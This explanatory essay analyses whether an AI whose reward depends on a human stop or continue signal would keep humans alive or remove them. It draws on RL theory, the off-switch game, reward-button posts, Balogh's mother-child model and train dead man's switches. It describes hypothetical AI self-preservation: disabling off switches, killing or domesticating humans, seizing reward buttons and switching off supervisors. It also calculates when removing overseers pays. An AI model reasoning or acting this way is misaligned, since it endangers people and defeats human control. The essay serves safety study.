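# Would a human stop signal in its reward make a utility-maximising AI protect human survival?

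## Reward, utility and the off switch

A stop signal is a human act that halts or penalises an AI system, such as pressing a button or entering a command at a terminal. AI safety researchers have mostly asked whether a capable system would let people send one. A different question is whether a system would protect humans if its reward depended, at every moment, on what they sent through its shutdown control. One view, called the preservation argument, is that such a system has reason to keep humans alive because they are the source of the signal. The opposing view is that it has reason to remove them because they can stop it.

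In both arguments, the AI is an agent that chooses actions to maximise some number. Much depends on which number that is and how much weight the agent gives its future.

### Reward, return and discounting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Developers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call it a cornerstone of fine-tuning large language models, where the reward often comes from human feedback.

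The standard model of such a system is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its parts as a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent observes the current state and acts. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and the action.

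The reward hypothesis is the idea that designers can express goals as rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot in a maze that receives a reward of −1 for every time step. This makes the shortest path the best one, so designers don't have to describe the path.

A good agent has to look past the next reward, so it maximises the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

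Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and γ is 0.99. Its return is

G = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …

Everything after the leading 1 is the same sum again, shrunk by a factor of 0.99. So G = 1 + 0.99G, which gives 0.01G = 1 and G = 100. An endless stream of reward has a finite worth, and the general formula is 1/(1 − γ): 10 at γ = 0.9, and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. (Some authors multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ to keep it on the same scale as the rewards. The ranking of plans stays the same.)

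The first 100 steps supply about 63 of that total of 100, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an "effective horizon" as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards make up no more than a chosen fraction of the total. With γ = 0.99 and the fraction set at one per cent, the horizon is 459 steps. That is under eight minutes if a step lasts a second, and about fifteen months if it lasts a day.

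*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers a second way to read γ, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of dropping permanently into a "death" state where it earns nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 and no risk of ending therefore ranks its options exactly as it would if it did not discount but had a 1% chance of ending at each step. An off switch that somebody might press adds a real risk of the same form.

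### What it means to maximise utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A utility-maximising agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) used a theorem from economics to argue that an advanced AI would tend to act as a utility maximiser. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro expected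 that an AI able to rewrite itself would find such faults in its own preferences and remove them, if doing so did not take too many resources. This leaves open whether real systems come close to this ideal.

Maximising a reward signal is only one way of maximising utility. Omohundro's lecture gives the example of a chess robot with a register that counts the games it has won. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it does better by running a small program that keeps raising the number than by playing chess, but raising the number gains it nothing if its utility depends on games actually won.

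Some formal models have no reward signal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe a universe divided into regions. Each region can be in various states, each state has a value for the agent, and the agent picks the strategy that leads to the final arrangement with the highest total value. A message from a human matters to such an agent only through its effects on the world, whereas an agent that maximises its reward signal may be built to collect the message itself. The preservation argument is about this second type of agent.

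### Final and instrumental goals

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that an onlooker can explain this in two ways. She may like the taste of vegetables, in which case eating them is a final goal, something she pursues for its own sake. Or she may care about her health and think vegetables are good for it. Eating them is then an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it helps her reach something else, even if she dislikes the taste.

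Alice eats the same vegetables whether she does it for her health or for the taste. But if a tablet gave her all the same health benefits, she could stop eating them if health was her reason, and would carry on if it was taste. An instrumental goal lasts only while it remains the best available way to achieve the final goal. In the preservation argument, human survival is an instrumental goal, as eating vegetables is for an Alice who cares only about her health.

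Confusing means with ends can make an agent perform very badly. Marklund and his co-authors built a Markov decision process with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1 per step, and an end with a large reward that the agent can reach only rarely. The right policy is to pass through the means on the way to the end. They then gave the agent a reward function that also assigned the means a little value of its own. When the end's reward was large enough and the end was rare enough, the best policy under that function was to stay at the means forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward function.

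### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind his lecture, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives". Such systems, he argued, will improve themselves, turn their goals into explicit utility functions, and guard both those functions and the systems that measure utility against interference. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to counteract them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained self-protection using the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off.

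The philosopher Nick Bostrom worded the idea more carefully and gave it its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining any of several things would raise the chance of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet he considered filing taxes a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today.

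Bostrom argued that an agent whose final goal reaches some way into the future has a reason to survive until then, because it can often make success more likely if it is still around to act. This holds even if the agent places no value on survival itself. He also noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, and that knowing an agent will try to survive is not enough to predict how it will do so.

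The claim is that a capable system with a goal may have a reason to stay active when staying active serves the goal. People sometimes read it more broadly, but Chin (2026) stresses in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that it does not mean every AI system will protect itself. Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about how strong the claim is.

### The coffee robot

The best-known illustration comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and AI researchers argued about it publicly in 2019. A robot earns its reward by delivering a cup of coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it earns nothing. Any chance of being switched off lowers its expected reward, so a plan that starts by disabling the switch can score higher than one that leaves the switch alone.

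As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Self-preservation of this kind doesn't depend on fear or a will to live. The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) attributes it to maximising expected utility and explicitly rules out a built-in instinct.

The earlier agent, which earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, has an expected return of 100 if nobody can switch it off. If there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody switches it off for good, each future reward is discounted for both delay and the risk that the agent will no longer be running to collect it. The expected return falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Disabling the switch immediately, with no loss of reward, would bring it back to 100. Even if disabling it took ten steps, during which the agent earned nothing and people could still press the switch, the expected return would be about 82, still far better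 than 50.

That result assumes that the agent gets more reward from running than from being off, which is not always true. Suppose the maze robot, which loses 1 at every step, is ten steps from the exit. Its return from walking out is about −9.6. If an agent that is off scores 0 and there is no reward at the exit, the robot does best by getting itself switched off at once. Russell wrote that AI systems will act to preserve themselves given "more or less *any*" definite objective, and Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, focuses on the "more or less". Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal, as a failsafe. For most tasks that people would pay a machine to do, though, the machine achieves less when it is off than when it is on, and Russell's example requires only that.

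### Threat and source of reward

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended his chess robot example to a case where the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it. Blocking one attempt would not be enough, so the robot acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently. A utility function that counts only chess games puts no negative weight on murder. Bostrom likewise concluded, more generally, that in many situations an agent would have an instrumental reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, which might include humans.

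Suppose the agent's reward at each step is a number that a living person sends, instead of a reward for chess games or cups of coffee. If nobody is left to send it, and nothing else can, the agent earns nothing from then on. It therefore has the same kind of instrumental reason to keep people alive as it has to stay switched on and protect its power supply.

Bostrom allowed that someone might set up a situation like this, in which an agent's best way of pursuing its ends was to promote human welfare. But he warned that the agent would behave well only while the situation lasted, and would turn on people as soon as it expected to gain more from destroying humanity than from cooperating. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached a similar result in their model, where agents trade and cooperate only as long as that gains them more than taking what they need by force.

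Neither warning settles what an agent would do when its reward really does come from people. The agent described earlier has an expected return of about 50, and its human overseers have a 1% chance of stopping it at each step. If its reward would continue without them, removing them without losing any reward in the process would raise that return to 100. If the reward would end with them, removing them would reduce it to zero. When the reward is delivered through the shutdown control, the people who can stop the agent also supply its reward, so maximising expected return appears to favour both disabling them and keeping them safe.

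## The argument from the stop signal to human survival

The preservation argument tries to show that the agent's reason to keep people safe is stronger than its reason to remove them. It needs six premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever maximises its expected return.
2. Its reward at each step depends on an act by living humans.
3. If humans die, the reward becomes worse than if they live.
4. No substitute is as good, costs included. (A substitute is anything other than a freely acting human that can produce the signal.)
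5. The agent gives enough weight to future reward.
6. This reason for keeping humans alive outweighs its reasons for removing them.

Conclusion: the agent has most reason to keep humans alive.

This version of the argument is reconstructed from forum threads, blog posts and papers written over more than a decade, none of which contains all six premises.

### How the premises fit together

The earlier agent, whose expected return is about 50 under the risk of shutdown and 100 without it, now considers a plan that would kill everyone. Its reward comes from living people (2), it falls if they die (3), and no replacement makes up the difference (4). Every later step would therefore give less reward than it would have with people alive. An agent that cares about those later steps (5) counts this loss against the plan. If the loss is larger than everything the agent would gain by killing people,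 including freedom from the risk of shutdown (6), the plan has a lower expected return than leaving people alive, and an agent that maximises expected return rejects it (1).

The sixth premise is more demanding than it looks. Imagine a machine that takes no resources to build and can send the signal, but earns the agent only 0.6 per step. It supplies less reward than a person, so the fourth premise holds. But it will never stop the agent, so killing everyone and relying on the machine would give an expected return of 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is more than 50. With these numbers, the argument works only if the best substitute supplies no more than about half the reward that people do.

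Each premise is necessary, because without it there are agents that have no sufficient reason to keep people alive:

| Premise that fails | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent maximises expected return | An agent trained with a reward button ends up caring only about solving puzzles, so it loses nothing it wants when the button goes quiet. |
| 2. Reward depends on living humans | A chess program earns its reward from a counter of games won, which keeps working after everyone has died. |
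| 3. Human death makes the reward worse | An agent earns 1 at every step unless somebody presses "stop", so it earns 1 for ever once nobody is left to press. |
| 4. No substitute is as good | A robot arm presses the button as reliably as any person and costs almost nothing to run. |
| 5. Future reward has enough weight | An agent with γ = 0 counts only the current step, so it loses nothing if people's deaths end its reward from the next step onwards. |
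| 6. The reason to keep humans outweighs the reasons to remove them | An agent has the machine that earns it 0.6 per step, so killing everyone raises its expected return from 50 to 60. |

The fifth premise, about future reward, affects whether the AI would kill people as well as whether it would protect them. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* discusses the possibility that a very powerful AI would doom itself by killing everyone. It concedes that this would not deter an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize control of resources, and so less reason to kill people.

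In the running example, an agent with γ = 0.99 would lose about 50 if the human signal ended, and gain about 50 if only the shutdown risk ended. At γ = 0.9, it would lose about 9.2 and gain only about 0.8. Lowering γ makes the agent less patient, which weakens its motive to remove people much more than its motive to leave them alive.

However, an impatient agent would also be poor at protecting humans. Suppose a disaster 50 steps away will kill everyone and end the reward. At γ = 0.99, preventing it is worth about 18 to the agent today. At γ = 0.9, preventing it is worth about 0.03, so the agent would do almost nothing about the disaster until it was close.

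### Keeping people alive for the signal

Keeping people alive might take very little of a powerful AI's resources. If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* estimates that a person needs around 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny amount for a system that can harvest the energy of stars. But the AI would use that energy to keep people alive only if it cared about human survival or about something that human survival would bring.

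The preservation argument gives the agent a reason of the second sort. The agent keeps people alive for the reward they send, as Alice might eat vegetables only for her health, and it need not value human life for its own sake. While it has no good substitute for people, it may treat them as well as an agent that cared about them would, so its behaviour alone may not reveal its motive.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that the agent will let people stop it. The agent has options besides killing people and leaving everything alone. Suppose one circuit in the shutdown control halts the agent and another carries its reward. By cutting only the first, the agent could raise its expected return from 50 to 100 while everyone stayed alive and free to send the signal. All six premises could be true of an agent that did this, because they compare a world with people to a world without them, not an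 agent that people can stop to one that they can't.

Keeping people alive is also different from serving their interests. A tobacco company needs living customers who choose to buy cigarettes, but the cigarettes shorten their lives. Similarly, the agent needs living people who choose to send the signal, but flattering or deceiving them may work better than helping them.

### Arguments that AI will need people

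The preservation argument belongs to a wider family of arguments that AI will spare humanity because it needs something from us. *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments* is a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The poster had found few arguments that an AI would lose something essentially irreplaceable by destroying humans, and asked readers for more. One that the poster had found was Samuel Butler's 1863 claim that machines will need people to help them reproduce.

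Readers suggested others. One reported that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had described humanity in an interview as a kind of backup system, since people would rebuild advanced machines if all the existing ones disappeared. Another asked whether it would count if designers made an AI believe that it was in a simulation and that an overseer outside would shut it down for wiping out humanity. That suggestion does involve a threat of shutdown, but the threat comes from the overseer, not from the people the AI spares.

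Some replies pointed out that an AI could need humans without serving their interests. One commenter joked that human souls might turn out to have a special ability to recognise mathematical truths. Machines would then keep people in "truth farms" and make them spend most of their lives judging mathematical statements. People would survive only until the machines worked out how to isolate the soul.

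The poster was collecting material for a survey of responses to AI risk, later published as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). The published survey discusses the related claim that AI would gain more from trading with humans than from harming them. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that this assumes the AI would be unable or unwilling to eliminate its human partners and replace them with better ones.

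*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* comes closer to the conclusion of the preservation argument. It suggests that a superhuman AI might realise that it lives in symbiosis with humans and, to protect its own survival and theirs, act against threats such as nuclear proliferation and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such an AI needs people for its own survival. An agent that needs them for its reward could have a reason to protect them even if it didn't need them to keep running.

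### Early discussions of reward buttons

People who discussed reward buttons mostly worried that the agent would take the button for itself. In the forum thread *Did you check the claim that we have something dangerously unfriendly?*, the agent was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser. A participant suggested that after seizing its button, AIXI might press it and do nothing else, fly off in a spaceship to press it somewhere with plenty of solar energy, or kill all humans so that nobody could shut it down.

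The participant expected AIXI to just press the button until it ran out of electricity, because AIXI does not model the machine running it as itself. Another commenter replied that any agent that plans ahead will also try to shape its future. Laurent Orseau, an AI researcher quoted in the thread, thought that an agent beyond the reach of human threats "will only consider us as tools".

In all three scenarios the agent already controls the button, so it no longer needs people to press it, and they matter to it only because they might interfere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same change in an agent capable of reward tampering, which means taking control of the process that produces the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It compares the agent to a grizzly bear that realises it can just take the fish. The agent's best policy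 then includes preventing humans from turning off the computer or ending the tampering. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* adds that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risks to its reward, which include asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked for a reward that an AI could not take so easily. He imagined an AI that values secret strings of numbers for their own sake. Its operators hand over the strings one at a time and can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. The first string would give the AI 99% of the most utility it could ever have, the second 99% of what was left, and so on. This works like a very low discount factor, so the AI would gain little from a long plan to collect more strings and could lose much by risking the next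 one.

He also saw how the scheme might fail. The AI might see a risk that its operator would change his mind, demand more, or become incapacitated. If those risks together exceeded the risk of trying to seize control, the AI would do better to try. This matters for the preservation argument because an agent that depends on a mortal operator might protect his health, or it might try to stop depending on him.

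*Reward button alignment*, a more recent post that quotes this passage from Bostrom, examines an AI that gets reward when somebody presses a physical button on a wall. Once it has been rewarded a few times while watching somebody press the button, the AI comes to want more presses, much as a person becomes addicted to a drug. People can then get useful work out of it. In one example, the AI receives $100,000 to invest, and its owner promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion and a year of checks finds no wrongdoing.

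According to the post, this arrangement would last only until the AI could manipulate people or take the button. After that, it might force people to press the button, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to do it. It would probably want to wipe out most or all humans to protect its setup, though it might instead "domesticate" them into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. The post treats this choice as uncertain because it depends on how motives learned in training would carry over to an unfamiliar situation. If the AI domesticated humans, something like humanity would survive but have no power over its own future.

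### Paying an AI to accept shutdown

A stop signal could also come with a reward. In 2022 a newcomer to the field asked LessWrong readers about a button that kills an AI but instantly gives it a reward equal to its estimate of its expected discounted future reward. In the question, *What is wrong with this approach to corrigibility*, "corrigibility" meant only that an AI lets people turn it off.

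An agent that earns 1 at every step from a source that doesn't involve people, with γ at 0.99, has an expected return of 100. If somebody presses the button, the agent loses that future reward but receives 100 at once. The risk of a press therefore no longer lowers its expected return, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the button.

But the compensating reward gives the agent no reason to protect the person who might press the button, because the agent expects 100 whether that person lives or dies. One reply made a similar point about the button itself, that the AI would have no incentive to ensure that it, or any other agents it built, could still be shut down. The compensating reward removes one motive for killing people, but the stop signal can't support the preservation argument if the agent is indifferent to receiving it.

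In other replies, people asked whether the AI would press the button itself or get humans to press it. One imagined the AI attacking people so that somebody would rush to shut it down. If the compensating reward exactly matched the reward the AI expected from continuing to run, the AI would neither gain nor lose from this, and the harm to people would not count against the plan. If it expected 100, a compensating reward of 101 would give it a reason to provoke a shutdown, while 99 would give it a small reason to prevent one. The poster thought that setting the right amount should not be especially hard, because many reinforcement learning systems already store the required estimate as an explicit number.

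Another reader objected that the calculation assumes the AI places no value on what happens after it is destroyed. An AI might care about that future, and then the compensating reward would not leave it indifferent. The reader suggested that the button should also set all later reward to zero.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, went further and proposed AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argued that their proposal can overcome the worry that such an AI would manipulate humans into shutting it down. If the AI can't shut itself down, it has a reason to keep somebody alive to do it, but that reason ends with the shutdown.

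One reply to the 2022 question described how an AI might come to resist shutdown even if its reward gave it no reason to. Suppose developers train two copies of a model and then try to shut both down. The first is indifferent and lets them. The second, by some fluke, stops them, although it gains no reward for this, so only the second is still running afterwards. The commenter used the term "raw existential signal" for this effect, in which trying to shut models down also selects for those that resist, whatever reward the developers design.

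## Whether silence counts as permission or as a stop

The third premise of the preservation argument is that the agent's reward falls if humans die. Dead people send no signals, so whether the premise is true depends on what reward the agent receives when no signal arrives. The agent's designers determine this, perhaps without noticing.

A wire from a button to the agent's controls can carry either a stop signal or a continue signal. If a voltage on the wire means "stop", the agent carries on while there is no voltage, whereas if it means "continue", the agent halts when there is none. A continue signal is a human act that the agent needs in order to carry on or to earn its reward. The agent's interest in the person at the button is therefore very different in the two designs, even though the button and the wire might look the same.

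### One agent, two designs

The agent from the earlier examples, which earns 1 at every step with γ = 0.99, can illustrate this. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

In the example so far, people halt the agent by sending a stop signal, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step. Leaving them alone is then worth about 50 to the agent, and removing them without losing any reward is worth 100.

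Now suppose the agent needs a continue signal, and there is a 1% chance at each step that people stop sending it for good. If the agent leaves them alone, its return is again 50. If it removes them, it collects its reward for the current step and then halts, so its return is 1. Removing people therefore lowers the agent's return by about 49, whereas in the first design it raises the return by about 50.

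The gain under the stop signal is large enough to justify a risky attempt. If people halted the agent immediately after a failed attempt, the agent would break even at roughly a 50% chance of failure. Under the continue signal, even an attempt certain to succeed would be a bad plan.

An agent might lower the 1% risk by behaving well enough that people had no reason to halt it. If the risk fell to zero, leaving people alone would be worth 100, the same as removing them, so the agent would have no reason to do either or to protect people. People can help an agent's reward through a stop signal only by not sending it, and dead people don't send it either. A stop signal alone therefore cannot make the third premise true.

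Russell's coffee robot is subject to a stop signal, since it carries on unless somebody switches it off. In his formal version of the example, the robot disables the human. *The Off-Switch Game* also concerns a switch that people have to press. It found that an agent that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, except when the human is perfectly rational. Such a human would press the switch only when halting the agent was the better outcome, so the agent would gain nothing by disabling it.

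### Penalties, bonuses and partial rewards

A signal can change the agent's reward without halting it. Suppose the agent keeps running but loses 10 whenever people turn on a penalty signal, which they do on 1% of steps. Its average reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per step, so keeping people is worth 90 and removing them is worth 100. With a penalty of 50, keeping people would be worth only 50, while removing them would still be worth 100. If the agent can't avoid the penalty by behaving better, a larger penalty only strengthens its motive to remove the people who impose it.

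A bonus has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent earns 1 for its task and another 1 whenever a human holds down a key, which happens on 99% of steps. Keeping people is worth 199, while removing them is worth 100. The third premise is true in this design, but removing people would still be the better plan if it freed enough land, energy or computing power to raise the task reward from 1 to more than 1.99 per step.

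Designers might also want a system to keep doing something useful when nobody answers, so they might reduce its reward during silence instead of cutting it to zero. In the version where people can halt the agent, removing them is the worse plan as long as the reward during silence is less than about half the normal reward. If the agent gets a hundredth of the task reward during silence, removing people would have to raise the task reward about fiftyfold to be worthwhile. If it gets nothing during silence, no increase in the task reward can make removing people worthwhile, because the agent never collects it.

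The third premise therefore requires that an endless silence be worth less to the agent than a future with people in it. This comparison depends partly on the reward the agent gets while running and what it counts as its reward after it halts, so calling the button "stop" or "continue" doesn't settle it.

### When running is worse than being off

The maze robot lost 1 at every step and had no reward to gain at the exit, so it did best by getting itself switched off. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the same can be true of an ideal agent. They studied AIXI and a version of it that already knows how its environment works. The probabilities these agents assign to their possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and his co-authors interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning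 it observes nothing more and takes no further actions.

They proved that, for an agent that maximises its return, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, in which every reward is 0. If all other rewards are zero or more, and the agent has some action with a positive expected return, it will not take an action that leads to certain death. If all other rewards are negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain death if one is available, because 0 is better than any return it could get by living.

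Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, because every plan gains or loses the same amount. Here it can change them, because the value of death stays at 0 while all the other rewards shift. Death is the worst outcome for the agent when rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best when they are between −1 and 0.

If the agent in the illustration loses 1 at every step instead of earning 1, its attitude to people reverses as well. These are its expected returns if it cannot switch itself off:

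| Reward per step while running | Human signal | People kept alive | People removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | Continue | 50 | 1 |
| −1 | Stop | −50 | −100 |
| −1 | Continue | −50 | −1 |

An agent that would rather be off has a reason to keep people alive until they send the stop signal. If it instead runs only while people send a continue signal, it has a reason to kill them, because their silence would halt it. The signal would then undermine the human survival it was meant to protect. Conitzer raises a similar danger, that an AI whose primary goal is shutdown might blow up the world to get itself shut down. Such an AI might also release other powerful AI systems first, to make sure it stayed off.

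Martin and colleagues thought negative rewards might be useful because an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to specify that level of competence in advance. They accepted that an agent trying to destroy itself is also dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to do so would be hard. They also warned that AIXI is impossible to compute, so agents that people can build may behave differently.

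They also show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along the course of action it actually takes, whatever the true chance is. AIXI has to learn this chance from experience, but it can only experience surviving, so each risky step it survives makes a safe environment look more likely.

If the agent in the illustration learned in this way, its motive to remove people would shrink the longer it ran. At an estimated halting risk of 0.1% per step, keeping people is worth about 91, so removing them would gain it only 9. At 0.01% the gain is about 1. This makes a stop signal less dangerous but gives the agent no reason to protect people. The effect could be weaker for an agent that had watched people shut down other systems, because it would have evidence besides its own survival. AIXI can also go on believing that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff,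 would kill it, so it might still expect people to halt it if it did something new that they objected to.

### The mother and the child

A recent model lets us calculate how much an agent must gain from good behaviour before it will tolerate a supervisor that can stop it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would relate to people as a mother does to her child. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reverses the roles. The "child" is a neural network in training, and the "mother" is a second network that supervises it and later leaves.

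In the training world, when nobody is waiting for water, there is a 50% chance at each step that one of two people will ask for some. The child then has two steps to bring it, which earns a token of thanks worth 3. The child can instead use a step for its own task, which earns a reward whose size Balogh varied. The discount factor is 0.95.

Balogh compared two ways for the mother to respond when the child is about to leave somebody thirsty. She can stop the child, which ends its run with no further reward, and bring the water herself. Or she can correct it by bringing the water and letting it carry on. The child never gains by ignoring a request if she stops it, however rewarding its own task is. If she corrects it, the child gains whenever its task is more rewarding than the thanks, and it always gains if it also receives the thanks for the water she brought.

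In training, stopping the child worked much better than correcting it, which did not teach it to serve people. The child that was stopped learned to serve them after a total of one to two and a half mistakes, measured by adding up its rate of mistaken proposals over training. It kept serving them even when its own task gave a reward of 4, more than the reward from thanks.

Balogh then gave the child a way to switch the mother off. This takes one step, after which nobody interrupts its reward again. The critical moment comes when a request has one step left. If r is the reward for the child's own task, R the thanks, and p the chance of a request, the child is indifferent between serving the request and switching the mother off when

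R/r = γ³p/(1 − γ + γp) = 0.8165.

If the thanks are worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task, the child does better by switching her off. While she is there, it has to give up some of its own reward whenever somebody asks for water. Switching her off loses it one step of work but frees it from all later requests. If switching her off took no time, the threshold would be 100%.

When thanks are worth 3, the child gains by switching the mother off only if its own task is worth more than about 3.67. The child that kept serving people when its task was worth 4 would therefore already have gained by switching her off, had it been able to. When the task is worth 6, by Balogh's equations, serving the urgent request and keeping the mother is worth about 104, and switching her off is worth 114.

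Simulations at 6 agreed with the calculation. In all five runs of each version in which the mother stopped the child, the child frequently switched her off. In the versions where she corrected it, the probability that it switched her off rounded to zero. The corrected child had little to gain by switching her off because she did the work in its place, not because it had learned to care.

The mother has a stop signal, and the child carries on if she is silent. Her power to stop the child made it obey her while she was there, but also gave it a reason to get rid of her. The result is exact, but it comes from a world with very few possible situations, and the training calculations used that world's rules directly. It therefore shows how the incentive works, but not how strong it would be in a large model.

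Balogh also checked whether weaker deterrents would protect the thirsty people. With a penalty of 10 for harm, the child prefers to cause harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 13. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 1,003. Reducing the value of a harmful choice to a fixed fraction of what it would otherwise be also fails if the reward for causing harm is large enough. When the fraction is one half, a single extra reward of more than 36 outweighs the reduction, and when it is one millionth, a reward of about 34 million is needed. A large enough gain from removing people also outweighs the bonus for holding down a key.

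If the value of every action is known to lie between −M and M, a fixed penalty above 2M is enough to rule out the harmful ones. Balogh prefers a veto that excludes harmful actions before the child compares rewards. But the veto covers only harm to the people who need water, and Balogh acknowledges that it does not protect the supervisor.

### Dead man's switches on trains

Engineers have long used continue signals to guard against the death or collapse of a machine's operator. A dead man's switch stops a machine unless somebody keeps operating the switch. On many lawnmowers it is a lever that the user squeezes against the handle, and US law requires the blades of walk-behind mowers to stop within three seconds of the lever's release. On a train it is often a pedal or a handle, and releasing it cuts the power and applies the brakes.

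In January 2003 a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall, in New South Wales, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigation report, *Waterfall*, concluded that the driver had very probably become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station. The train had a dead man's pedal, but it kept accelerating at full power and reached about 117 km/h on the curve, where the limit was 60.

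The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators asked police volunteers of his height and weight to act as unconscious drivers in a simulator, and confirmed the results on a real train. They found that a driver of more than 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal could hold it in position with the weight of his legs alone. An instructor had reported in 1988 that his own legs were heavy enough to do this. The railway and the manufacturer later exchanged letters about the pedal, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had made it safer. Australia's transport safety agency, the ATSB, also found that leg weight can keep such a pedal at the right pressure whether or not the driver is conscious.

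The Waterfall rail accident casts doubt on the assumption that dead people send no signal. The system was meant to register silence when the driver was incapacitated, but its sensor measured pressure, which the driver's unconscious body still supplied. An AI's continue signal would have the same problem if its source could outlast the person, such as a logged-in account or a weight on a key. The third premise is true only if people's deaths interrupt the signal the agent receives.

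Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a flag between it and the desk. NSW Ministry of Transport investigators examined a random sample of 29 carriages and found wear marks matching this practice in every one. The flag stick replaced the driver's foot, and an AI with a strong interest in its continue signal might look for a similar substitute.

One answer to the leg-weight problem is to require a fresh act at regular intervals. If the driver does nothing for a set time, a vigilance control shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and finally applies the brakes if the driver still hasn't responded. A study for the official inquiry concluded that such a system would have prevented the Waterfall crash. The investigators cautioned that vigilance control could not fully replace the pedal, because a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest system completed its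 cycle.

### Timers on AI hardware

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a post on an online forum, proposes a similar device for AI. A mechanical timer cuts the power to a cluster of the chips that run an AI unless a human operator resets the timer. In one version, the operators have to reset it within a week. Unlike an ordinary off switch, the timer does not rely on somebody noticing a problem and reacting in time.

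Cutting an AI's power after it had killed everyone wouldn't save them, so the switch would protect people only if the AI knew about it beforehand and took it into account. The switch would also have to work quickly. Suppose the agent in the illustration kills everyone just after a reset and keeps earning 1 per step until the week runs out. If a step lasts a day, it collects seven more rewards, worth about 6.8, which is far less than the 50 it expects from leaving people alone. If a step lasts an hour, it collects 168 rewards, worth about 82, so killing everyone is the better plan even though the switch works perfectly.

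With these numbers, the switch deters the agent only if it fires within about 69 steps. Until it fires, silence counts as permission, just as it does under a stop signal. The time limit therefore has to be short compared with how far ahead the agent looks, and a very impatient agent might need a limit of only a few steps. A short limit would require people to check in more often, and the system would halt whenever they forgot. According to the post, accidental halts are a small problem because the operators can reset the switch.

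One reader of the post imagined a trusted operator blackmailing the AI by threatening to let the switch fire unless it did what he wanted. Anyone who can withhold a continue signal has power over an agent that depends on it. The agent also needs somebody to send the signal, but that doesn't commit it to keeping that particular person.

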